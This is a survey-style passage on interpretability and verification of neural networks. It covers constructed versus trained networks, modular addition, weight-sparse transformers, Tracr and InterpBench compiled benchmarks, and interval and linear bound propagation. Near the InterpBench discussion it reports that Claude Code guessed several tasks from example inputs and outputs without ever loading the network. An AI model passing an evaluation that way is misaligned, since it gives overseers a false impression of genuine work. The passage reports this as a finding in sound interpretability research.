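Chen and Muñoz Ewald call a dataset sequentially linearly separable if its classes can be collapsed to points one at a time under two conditions. Each class must be separable by a single hyperplane from the points to which earlier classes have collapsed and from all the data of later classes. That hyperplane must also pass through a point between the class's average and the centre of all the averages, and the class collapses to that point. Some datasets have only one order that works.

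Their theorem states that a ReLU network with Q hidden layers of width M can reach zero loss on Q such classes in M dimensions, provided that the class averages are linearly independent and so are the labels. Independence requires at least as many dimensions as classes. Three clusters in the plane are one dimension short, so the theorem does not cover the example above, which needed a bias in the last layer to make up for this.

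The solutions can be described with Q(M + 2) numbers. Each class needs M numbers for the direction of its hyperplane, one for the angle of the cone and one for the position of the collapse point. For ten classes of 784-pixel images, that is 7,860 numbers, compared with about 6.2 million weights and biases in the network. Rebuilding the network would also require the ten class averages, which add 7,840 numbers.

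Real images may not satisfy the condition, which requires one hyperplane to separate the first class from all the others. Hajnal's program needed at least 11 hyperplanes for every handwritten digit, which suggests that no digit could be the first class.

*Explicit neural network classifiers for non-separable data* (Muñoz Ewald, 2025) extends the method to two classes that no hyperplane can separate. One class lies inside a simplex (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space) and the other outside it. Two hidden layers are enough. The first needs one more unit than there are input dimensions, so in the plane it needs three, one for each edge of the triangle. Each unit outputs zero on the inner side of its edge and a positive number beyond it, so their sum is zero inside the triangle and positive outside. This is close to Chu and Kuo's polygon, but with ReLU units instead of sigmoid gates.

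### Does gradient descent reach these solutions?

The theorems prove that these zero-loss solutions exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. *Derivation of effective gradient flow equations and dynamical truncation of training data* (Chen, 2025) partly addresses this gap for gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If nearly all of a class's data is already suitably placed in the region that a layer collapses, the flow moves the rest into that region and shrinks the class to a point in finite time.

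The proof needs strong assumptions. Chen measures the loss in the input space instead of at the output, keeps the map to the output fixed, restricts the form of the weights and assumes that each layer affects only one class. Even then, if a class begins entirely in the region that its layer leaves unchanged, the gradient is zero and the class never collapses. Chen and Muñoz Ewald also mention an earlier result that identifies 2^Q − 1 local minima with a loss above zero for clustered data with Q classes in Q dimensions. There is one for each way of leaving at least one class uncollapsed, which makes 1,023 for ten classes.

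Experiments provide suggestive evidence in the other direction. When training continues towards zero loss, the examples of each class come to have nearly identical activations near the output, which is called neural collapse. The constructed networks collapse exactly, since every class is a single point by the last hidden layer. But a trained network could reach a similar result by shrinking all the classes a little at every layer, instead of collapsing one class per layer as the constructed networks do. Measuring each class's spread after every layer would distinguish the two.

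### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt part of InceptionV1, an older trained image classifier with neurons that respond to curves of particular orientations. They worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons from earlier ones that detect lines and edges. They then used the same ideas to build an artificial version from scratch, writing a short program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers.

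They compared the two versions by measuring their responses to synthetic curves, and report that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that they understood how the curve detectors work, because a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to produce the right responses. It is weaker evidence about the classifier's decisions, which also depend on how later layers use small differences between the two versions.

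*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. This reveals curve detectors that are not apparent from individual neurons and that fill gaps in the original set. A hand-built copy of only the neurons that someone can recognise may therefore leave out part of what the network computes.

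### Modular addition

Modular addition allows a closer comparison, because a formula gives every weight of a network that solves it. The operation works like a clock with p hours, where n + m wraps around when it reaches p. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used p = 97 and a network with one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The network receives n and m and has one output for each possible answer q.

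In Gromov's formula, each hidden unit has a frequency k. Leaving out scale factors, the unit adds a wave in n to a wave in m and squares the result:

(cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂))².

Squaring multiplies the two waves together, and a product of cosines contains a cosine of the sum of their angles. The unit's output therefore includes a wave in n + m, with phase φ₁ + φ₂. The weight from the unit to output q is cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases cancel and the unit contributes a term proportional to

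cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p).

This cosine is 1 at every frequency for the right answer, so the contributions add up, while for a wrong answer they cancel. With p = 3 and n + m − q = 1, for example, the cosines at k = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which sum to zero. Squaring also produces some unwanted waves, but Gromov chooses φ₁ and φ₂ at random, so these waves mostly cancel when there are many units.

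Training from random weights produced solutions of the same form. The weights were waves with the expected frequencies, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero. The match was closer with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, than with plain gradient descent. The trained phases were not independent random numbers, and they cancelled the unwanted waves better than Gromov's did, so the trained network was more accurate than one of the same width built from the formula.

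The networks first fitted the training examples without the wave structure and still failed on new ones. They developed the waves and began to generalise much later in training, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Someone who stopped training as soon as the networks fitted their examples would not have found the readable solution.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had studied the same task by starting with a trained network. They reverse-engineered the algorithm learned by a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the comparison to sums with more terms. A network trained to add four numbers modulo 11 learned weights "qualitatively similar" to those from a formula.

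For this task, then, a constructed network is hardly easier to read than a trained one once someone knows the formula. But few tasks are so regular. Even here, a person inspecting the trained weights would have to think of looking for waves, whereas someone who built the network would already know they were there.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested an extreme form of the rival view, that sparsity matters more than where the weights came from. They trained small transformers on Python code, starting from random weights and without assigning a function to any unit. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

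They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could perform the task while every other unit stayed fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

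The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching closing mark.

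Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes, which is a harder test of understanding than describing it. One model detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggests that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

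Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and understanding each one took about a day of a researcher's work. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might be able to find and read the circuit without knowing the task. The bracket circuit is much more entangled, with about 1,500 such connections when counting its less important components.

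At a fixed total size, models with more zero weights have smaller circuits but are also worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. They could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists scale and the amount of computation required as the main obstacles.

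### How well the sparse results have held up

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and on the third only some did. But Drori also found that the search for circuits can produce a misleading account of the model. In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that follows a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", which makes no sense in English. The search found one with about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 units.

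Some units also had different roles in the circuit and in the complete model. One unit in a circuit tracked whether the first name in a sentence was female, but in the complete model its final activation did not depend on that name. Drori attributes this to the search method, not sparse training. He replaced removed units with zeros instead of averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

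In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested the premise that each weight has a known purpose on individual weights. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

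| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training made a large difference, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. The rules that passed describe only when a weight matters, while someone who builds a network by hand also knows the purpose they assigned to a weight.

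Making a network sparse after training may not make it easier to inspect. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from transformers that classify images, then restored some of their lost accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups, but the circuits for recognising individual classes did not get smaller. These circuits contained 15.0% of the units on average in the dense model, and were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger in the main set of pruned models.

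Zhang's circuits did have fewer connections, but only because pruning had removed connections everywhere. Gao and colleagues also counted connections, so part of their 16-fold reduction could have the same cause. That cause is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because Drori counted units and still found smaller circuits in most comparisons.

Limiting how many neurons are active at once, instead of limiting the weights, can also make neurons easier to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a model on children's stories in which each layer had 8,192 neurons but only eight could be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron, then used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with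 the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed layers eight times as wide to match that loss.

Ordinary language models may also be more readable than many researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons describe these models' computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do, and they use the neurons to trace circuits.

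### Agreement between different random starts

If training reliably led to the same boundary from any random start, an analyst who understood one network might be able to apply that understanding to others. *Investigating Reproducibility from the Decision Boundary Perspective* raises the question of whether this happens in image classifiers, and whether some architectures are more consistent than others.

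Chu and Kuo's results suggest that networks trained from different random starts learn similar regions when the target is a simple shape in the plane. With 16 hidden units, all four of their runs reached an IoU of at least 0.9548 with the target disc. Because 1 − IoU satisfies the triangle inequality, any two of the trained regions must have an IoU of at least 0.91 with each other. With 32 units, that minimum is about 0.95. The training examples covered the window densely, which left little room for the regions to differ. Where examples are sparse, as in most of the space of possible images, good accuracy does not guarantee that the regions will be similar.

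Networks can also give the same answers but compute them differently. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with the same architecture to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared circuits in dense models with those in models that had 75% of their weights set to zero. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance.

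When Sheng and Fu instead compared which attention heads the circuits used, the overlap was much higher. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule had selected the same heads in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The models differed in sparsity as well as in their trained weights, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of random starts. Any test that did would also require deciding what counts as the same circuit.

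## Transformers compiled from programs as tests of interpretability methods

An analyst's account of a circuit in an ordinary network is hard to check because nobody knows the correct account. Since 2023, researchers have built transformers with known mechanisms by translating short programs into weights. They can run standard interpretability tools on these networks and score the results against the program.

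A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Attention heads bring information from other positions into a position's list. Feed-forward layers, which are small networks with one hidden layer, transform each list separately. Each layer adds its results to the existing lists, known together as the residual stream, and the final lists determine the output.

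### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler for programs written in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to match what transformers can do. RASP has two main kinds of operation. An elementwise operation performs the same calculation, such as tripling a number, at every position in the sequence. A select-aggregate operation chooses a set of positions for each position, then averages some value over that set.

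The compiler first lists every value each variable in the program could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. It then gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables. A categorical variable, such as the current token, gets one direction per possible value. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and its value is the distance along that direction.

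Elementwise operations become feed-forward layers. For categorical variables, these layers work as lookup tables.

Tracr turns select-aggregate operations into attention heads. A head gives each position a score and takes a weighted average, with weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and the others 0, so an unselected position gets e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a selected one, and the selected positions share practically all the weight equally. Every sequence also begins with a start marker, which can have a score of 50 so that it receives attention only when the program selects nothing else.

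One of Lindner and colleagues' examples calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 at each position that holds an x and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

The compiled network stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve of them encode the token, its position and a constant, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer does nothing, and is there only because the architecture alternates between attention and feed-forward layers. The first feed-forward layer computes `is_x`, the second attention layer computes the average, and the last feed-forward layer does nothing. For the sequence x, a, c, x, the numbers are:

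| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions selected | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0 to 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0 to 3 | 1/2 |

In this network every weight has a known purpose, and a reader with the compiler's labels can follow the whole calculation.

### Squeezing the program into fewer dimensions

Trained networks are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving some features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A newly compiled network has none. Lindner and colleagues added superposition to compiled networks by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream while freezing every other weight. Their loss penalised wrong outputs and differences between each layer's output in the compressed network and in the original. Chu and Kuo's loss for the discs had no term for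 the intermediate steps.

The network for counting x's worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Lindner and colleagues examined a version compressed to 8 dimensions. The most important variables, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input direction for the token x, mostly kept separate directions. The directions for the tokens a, b and c disappeared, since the program never needs to tell them apart. The directions for the positions overlapped, which does little harm because only one position is active at a time. `is_x` and the input direction for x also overlapped somewhat, but they carry nearly the same information.

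The compressed network for a second program, which sorts a list of distinct numbers, departed further from its source code. The program finds each number's place in the sorted list by counting how many numbers are smaller, then moves it there. The compressed network was still almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original network was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for the target place. The compiler had given this variable one direction for each possible place, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number.

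The change is fairly mild, because the network still appears to calculate the target place and use it to move the numbers. Someone with the compiler's notes would look for the right variable in the right layer but misread its format. However, the change happened even though gradient descent could adjust only one matrix and the loss rewarded preserving the intermediate steps. Ordinary training has neither restriction. The network's accuracy also didn't show that the notes were out of date.

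### Training a network to keep a mechanism

Most weights in a compiled transformer are zero, so they look very different from trained weights. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers to copy the internal steps of compiled ones, so that the weights would look ordinary but the mechanism would still be known.

Their method uses interchange interventions, in which part of a network runs on one input and the rest runs on another. Suppose the base input is x, a, c, x and the source input is a, x, x, c. We run the network on the base, but replace one component's output with what it would have been on the source. If that component computes `is_x`, the network should output 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, as if the x's were in the second and third positions.

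Gupta and colleagues matched each attention head and feed-forward layer in the compiled circuit to a component of the new network, which also had spare components. The training loss combines three penalties:

- **Interchange loss.** Make the same swap in both networks, and penalise any difference between their outputs.
- **Strictness loss.** Swap the output of a spare component, and penalise any departure from the correct answer for the base input.
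- **Behaviour loss.** Run the network without any swap, and penalise wrong answers.

The strictness loss is the new part, and an example shows why it is needed. A network might be meant to compute 3x + 2 in one component, while two spare components add x and −x. These additions cancel, so the network gives the right answer and passes every swap of the main component. But swapping one spare component changes the output, so the supposed circuit is not the whole mechanism.

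This method prescribes what each head or layer should compute, but not how its weights should compute it. The premise that every weight has a known purpose, which holds for Tracr's networks, therefore doesn't hold for these.

### Did the networks keep the mechanism?

Gupta and colleagues trained 16 main networks until they passed every swap on the validation data. Swapping a spare component almost never changed the output, but swapping a component in the circuit often changed it 100% of the time. The highest rate for a spare component was 9%, in the network for counting x's. Without the strictness loss, some spare components had large effects. Replacing a component's output with its average, instead of its output on another input, also clearly separated spare components from those in the circuit.

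The results were less reassuring when Gupta and colleagues replaced components' outputs with zeros, because some spare components had large effects. In a network that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing one spare component changed the network's output every time. This might mean, as they acknowledge, that the known circuits are not entirely correct. But many researchers consider zeroing outputs unreliable because it puts the network in a state that never occurs normally.

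Replacing all the spare components with their averages at once gave more worrying results. The accuracy of the classification networks ranged from 63% to 100%. The network for counting x's never got within 0.05 of the right fraction, and got within 0.25 only 84% of the time. It got within 0.5 in 98.9% of cases, but always answering 1/2 would do so every time. Gao and colleagues required their sparse circuits to pass this kind of test, and this network would fail it.

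One possible reason is that the original strictness loss swapped only one spare component at a time. Two spare components could then back each other up without penalty, or many small contributions could add up. Gupta and colleagues later added 69 networks, for which they swapped each spare component with a probability of 50%, so that several changed together. This should discourage such backups. The answer key for the original 16 networks is good but less exact than the one for a compiled network.

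The weights look more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's do. On the task of counting x's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 for identical distributions) between the weights in one layer and those of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for Tracr. As with Lutz and colleagues' histograms, similar distributions don't show that the weights are arranged in the same way. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that a circuit-finding method rejected at various thresholds and measured the resulting accuracy. These accuracies correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr.

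### How well circuit-finding methods did

The benchmark can score methods that search for circuits automatically. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output, cutting each connection whose removal makes little difference. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components or connections to keep. Edge attribution patching uses the network's gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once, and a refined version called integrated gradients smooths these estimates.

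Gupta and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked true connections above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares ACDC's scores on the 16 networks with those of each other method. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, counting ties as half.

| Rival method | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
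|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 91% |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 54% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 56% |

ACDC clearly beat the first two methods in the table. Its advantage over subnetwork probing on connections is statistically significant by the usual standard, but 54% is so close to the 50% expected by chance that the advantage hardly matters in practice.

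Some of the methods might do better on ordinary networks than they did on this benchmark. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. This could explain why subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching, which depend on gradients, did badly.

ACDC generally found circuits more easily in Tracr's networks than in these trained ones, ranking connections at least as well on the Tracr version in all but five cases. A method that works well on compiled weights may therefore work less well once training has replaced the zeros with nonzero values.

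Before such benchmarks, researchers often scored methods against circuits that people had found by hand. A popular choice was a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside this circuit affected the output more than some inside it, so a method could lose points for correctly identifying the outside components. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, avoids this problem by training a network to implement a known circuit for the same task.

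### More programs, and attempts to recover them

RASP programs are slow to write by hand. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 of them, collected with help from language models and compiled into transformers. The programs range from simple elementwise operations to one with 43 calls to RASP functions, and the largest network has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer checked each program's output on 1,000 examples and confirmed that the compiled transformer gave the same answers. GPT-4 Turbo, the best language model they tested, wrote 57 of 101 programs (56%) correctly in RASP, compared with 96% when it could use Python. Gupta and colleagues later trained networks for 59 of the TracrBench programs.

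In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random programs, compiled them into transformer weights, and trained another transformer to recover the programs from the weights. On new examples, 73% of its programs computed the right function, but only 26% matched the original code exactly. Some of the differences were trivial, such as taking the absolute value of a number that could never be negative.

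The decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it translated. Thurnherr and Riesen also point out that its output is not really readable, since a person can need several minutes to work out what a program of 5 to 12 lines does. Even with the exact program, an inspector therefore still has to work out what the network does.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tackle the harder problem of recovering programs from ordinarily trained transformers. They first rewrite the network as a program in a version of RASP, with a separate variable for each path through the layers. This program is exactly equivalent to the network if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers at each position. The program can be enormous, so they remove every part that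 has little effect on the output and, wherever they can, replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "select the matching token". They count the result as a success if it matches the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

One four-layer network learned to find the most frequent letter in a string. Its full program had 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. A one-layer network trained on the same task had a 56-line program, which pruning also reduced to three lines, and the two pruned programs are equivalent. Both networks count how often each letter occurs, which is a simpler method than the size of the four-layer network would suggest.

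Decompilation worked mainly for networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of 51 to 150 tokens.

| Type of task | Did the network handle longer sequences? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | No | 3 | 0 |
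| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | No | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues interpret the method's failures on networks that didn't generalise as a sign that those networks probably contain no short program. This is plausible, but the method may also have missed a program that was there. It failed on five networks that did generalise, which makes this a real possibility, and Huang and colleagues mention possible causes, such as layer normalisation that no linear operation can replace.

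The recovered programs were not always what a person would have written. For sorting, Tracr's program calculates every number's final place by counting, whereas the trained network outputs the smallest number larger than the one it has just output. The methods differ partly because the trained network has to output the list one number at a time, while Tracr's network outputs all the places at once.

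These results weaken the case for construction on small algorithmic tasks, as Gromov's did for modular addition, because training sometimes produces a network that people can reduce to a few readable lines. Huang and colleagues don't claim this for language models, whose training data are so varied that a short program for the whole model is unlikely. They think these models might still contain short programs for particular tasks.

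### Do results on compiled models carry over?

The main objection to these benchmarks is that a method could succeed on compiled networks by exploiting their unusually orderly structure. In Tracr's networks, each variable has its own directions in the residual stream, so a researcher can work out most of the program by looking at the values there. Lindner and colleagues accept this objection and recommend treating success as a "minimum bar" rather than full validation.

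Thurnherr and Scheurer reply that the tests are still useful because a method that can interpret trained weights should also be able to interpret Tracr's. Failure on a compiled network would therefore be enough to rule a method out, although a method that succeeds there may still fail on trained networks.

A method's failure on a benchmark should count against it only after someone has checked that the cause isn't peculiar to the benchmark. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might depend on properties that only real networks have. Gradients of normal size are probably one such property, since those in InterpBench are tiny. A method that fails there because the gradients are too small shouldn't be rejected for networks with normal gradients.

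There is some direct evidence about whether success carries over. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 84 circuits from InterpBench and asked them to explain the 163 components. The agents observed each component, proposed a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the network. The best agent correctly assigned 79% of components to one of five general roles, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Describing what a component did in its particular task was harder, and the best score was 0.59 out of 1.

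Khan and colleagues then tested three of the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. People rated the agents' descriptions of the circuit's ten components.

| Model running the agent | Description score on InterpBench circuits | Llama components right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
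| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The agent with the highest score on the benchmark did by far the worst on the real model. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the agents, but they are enough to show that a good benchmark score does not guarantee good results on a real model. Gemini's usual mistake was to treat a component as a cause of the answer because its activity was correlated with the answer. The Llama circuit includes components that look important but have little effect. The benchmark has few of these, because it gives the agents only components that belong to the circuit, and nearly all of those affect the answer.

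An agent can also do well on the benchmark without inspecting the network. Khan and colleagues compared their system with Claude Code, a general programming agent, on 31 of the tasks. Claude Code identified the overall task as often as their system did, but in four cases it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without ever loading the network. A good description of a network's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an agent has understood the mechanism.

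*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. It develops a score for whether two networks use the same mechanism, tests it on semi-synthetic networks with known programs, and then applies it to language models completing sentences about two people. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. The score averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. In this case, a method that worked on semi-synthetic networks also agreed with earlier findings about language models. Those findings could be wrong, though, because there is no known program to check them against.

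### The same boundary from different programs

The networks on which Sun and Toneva tested their score also show that different mechanisms can produce nearly the same decision boundary. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to train 100 different networks for each program. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so they accept and reject nearly the same lists.

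Their score compares how closely a network's internal activity resembles that of other networks with the same program and that of networks with a different one. It is near 1 if the two groups are indistinguishable and 0 if they are always distinguishable. Networks with the same program scored high. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting program averaged 0.01. Mapping which lists each network accepts could not have revealed these differences.

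Thurnherr and Riesen found the same thing on a larger scale. Of 10,000 random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were duplicates in their code.

Prescribing a network's mechanism is therefore a stronger condition than prescribing its boundary. If a network carries out a given program on every input, the program determines the boundary, but different programs can produce the same boundary, as the two versions of the diagonal strip showed. Even a successful set of interventions may not identify a single mechanism. Sun and Toneva note that researchers proved in 2025 that one circuit can fit several high-level algorithms.

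Interchange interventions could also test whether the gates in Chu and Kuo's planar networks keep their roles during training. In the square with corners at (±1, ±1), take (0, 0) as the base point and (2, 0) as the source, which lies outside only the right-hand edge. Replacing the right-hand gate's output with its value at the source lowers the total from 4 to 3, so the network should reject the point. Replacing any other gate's output in the same way should change nothing. The test would fail if the right-hand and top gates had exchanged lines during training. Adding the test to the training loss would penalise such an exchange as it happened.

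## What makes a network cheap or expensive to verify

Swapping gate outputs in the square network would test each gate's role at a few chosen points, but a proof has to cover every point in a region. Suppose we want to prove that the network accepts every input whose coordinates are both between −b and b, for some b below 1. A verifier covers this whole box at once by calculating a range of values for each unit.

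### A box inside the square

The simplest way to bound a network's outputs is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of each input, works out the range of each unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes these bounds as the fastest to compute but the least precise.

With κ = 30 and b = 0.8, the right-hand gate, σ(30(1 − x₁)), has its lowest output at x₁ = 0.8, where it equals σ(6), or about 0.9975. By symmetry, the other three gates have the same minimum, so the total is at least 3.99. This exceeds the threshold of 3.5, which completes the proof.

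With b = 0.95, each gate's minimum falls to σ(1.5), or about 0.818, and the bound on the total is only 3.27. The proof fails even though the property is true, since the lowest total in the box is 3.635, at the corners. The interval bound is too low because it adds the gates' minimums as if one input could produce them all. No input can, because the right-hand gate is lowest at x₁ = 0.95 and the left-hand gate at x₁ = −0.95.

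*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a ReLU example of the same problem. Two units compute x + 2 and 2 − x, for x between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 4, but interval bounds show only that it lies between 3 and 5.

Cutting the box into smaller boxes tightens the bound. Halving it at x₁ = 0 raises the bound for b = 0.95 to 3.45, which is still too low, but cutting it into quadrants gives 3.635 in each one. The network for the equivalent cube in ten dimensions has 20 gates, and verifying it could require halving the box in every dimension, which makes 1,024 boxes.

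A better remedy is to track how each gate depends on the input. Linear bound propagation does this by replacing each gate with a straight line that never rises above it. Over this box, the right-hand gate's line can join the gate's two end values, 1 at x₁ = −0.95 and 0.818 at x₁ = 0.95, because the gate's curve lies above that line. The left-hand gate's line has the opposite slope. When the verifier adds the two lines, the slopes cancel and leave 1.818 for the pair, or 3.635 for all four gates, which is the exact minimum, found without any cuts. The same cancellation works in ten dimensions.

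Someone who knew that the two gates correspond to opposite edges could have written a lemma that they are never both low inside the box. But linear bounds computed from the weights alone give the same result, so in this case the builder's notes do not reduce the verifier's work.

Making the gates steeper by doubling κ to 60 raises the interval bound for b = 0.95 to 3.81, and the proof that failed before now succeeds. But steepness is a problem when the region straddles a gate's line. Within 0.1 of its line, a gate with κ = 30 can output anything from 0.05 to 0.95, whereas one with κ = 3 stays between 0.43 and 0.57.

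### Units that could be on or off

A ReLU unit's effect on verification depends on whether its input can change sign within the region. A stable unit is either on or off throughout the region, so it acts as a linear function there. An unstable unit is on for some inputs in the region and off for others.

The XOR network has one stable unit and one unstable unit in the square that extends 0.2 in every direction from (1, 0), where s runs from 0.6 to 1.4. The first unit is stable because its input, s, is always positive. The second is unstable because its input, s − 1, runs from −0.4 to 0.4. Under interval bounds, the first unit's output is at least 0.6 and the second's is at most 0.4. The network's output is the first minus twice the second, so these bounds guarantee only that it is at least −0.2, which is below the threshold of one half.

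Splitting the problem into two cases, with the second unit off or on, leaves the two checks described earlier, and these complete the proof.

In the worst case, the number of cases to check grows like 2ᵁ for U unstable ReLUs (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), so each ReLU that a verifier can show to be stable halves that number. The total number of units is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need a split, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need one.

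Good verifiers rarely go through every case. In branch and bound, they split on one unit, recompute the bounds for each half, and drop any half in which the bounds already prove the property. Verifiers may also save work by using fewer variables to describe the cases. Exact methods usually give each unstable unit its own yes-or-no variable, but *SART* (2026) argues that not every unstable unit needs one.

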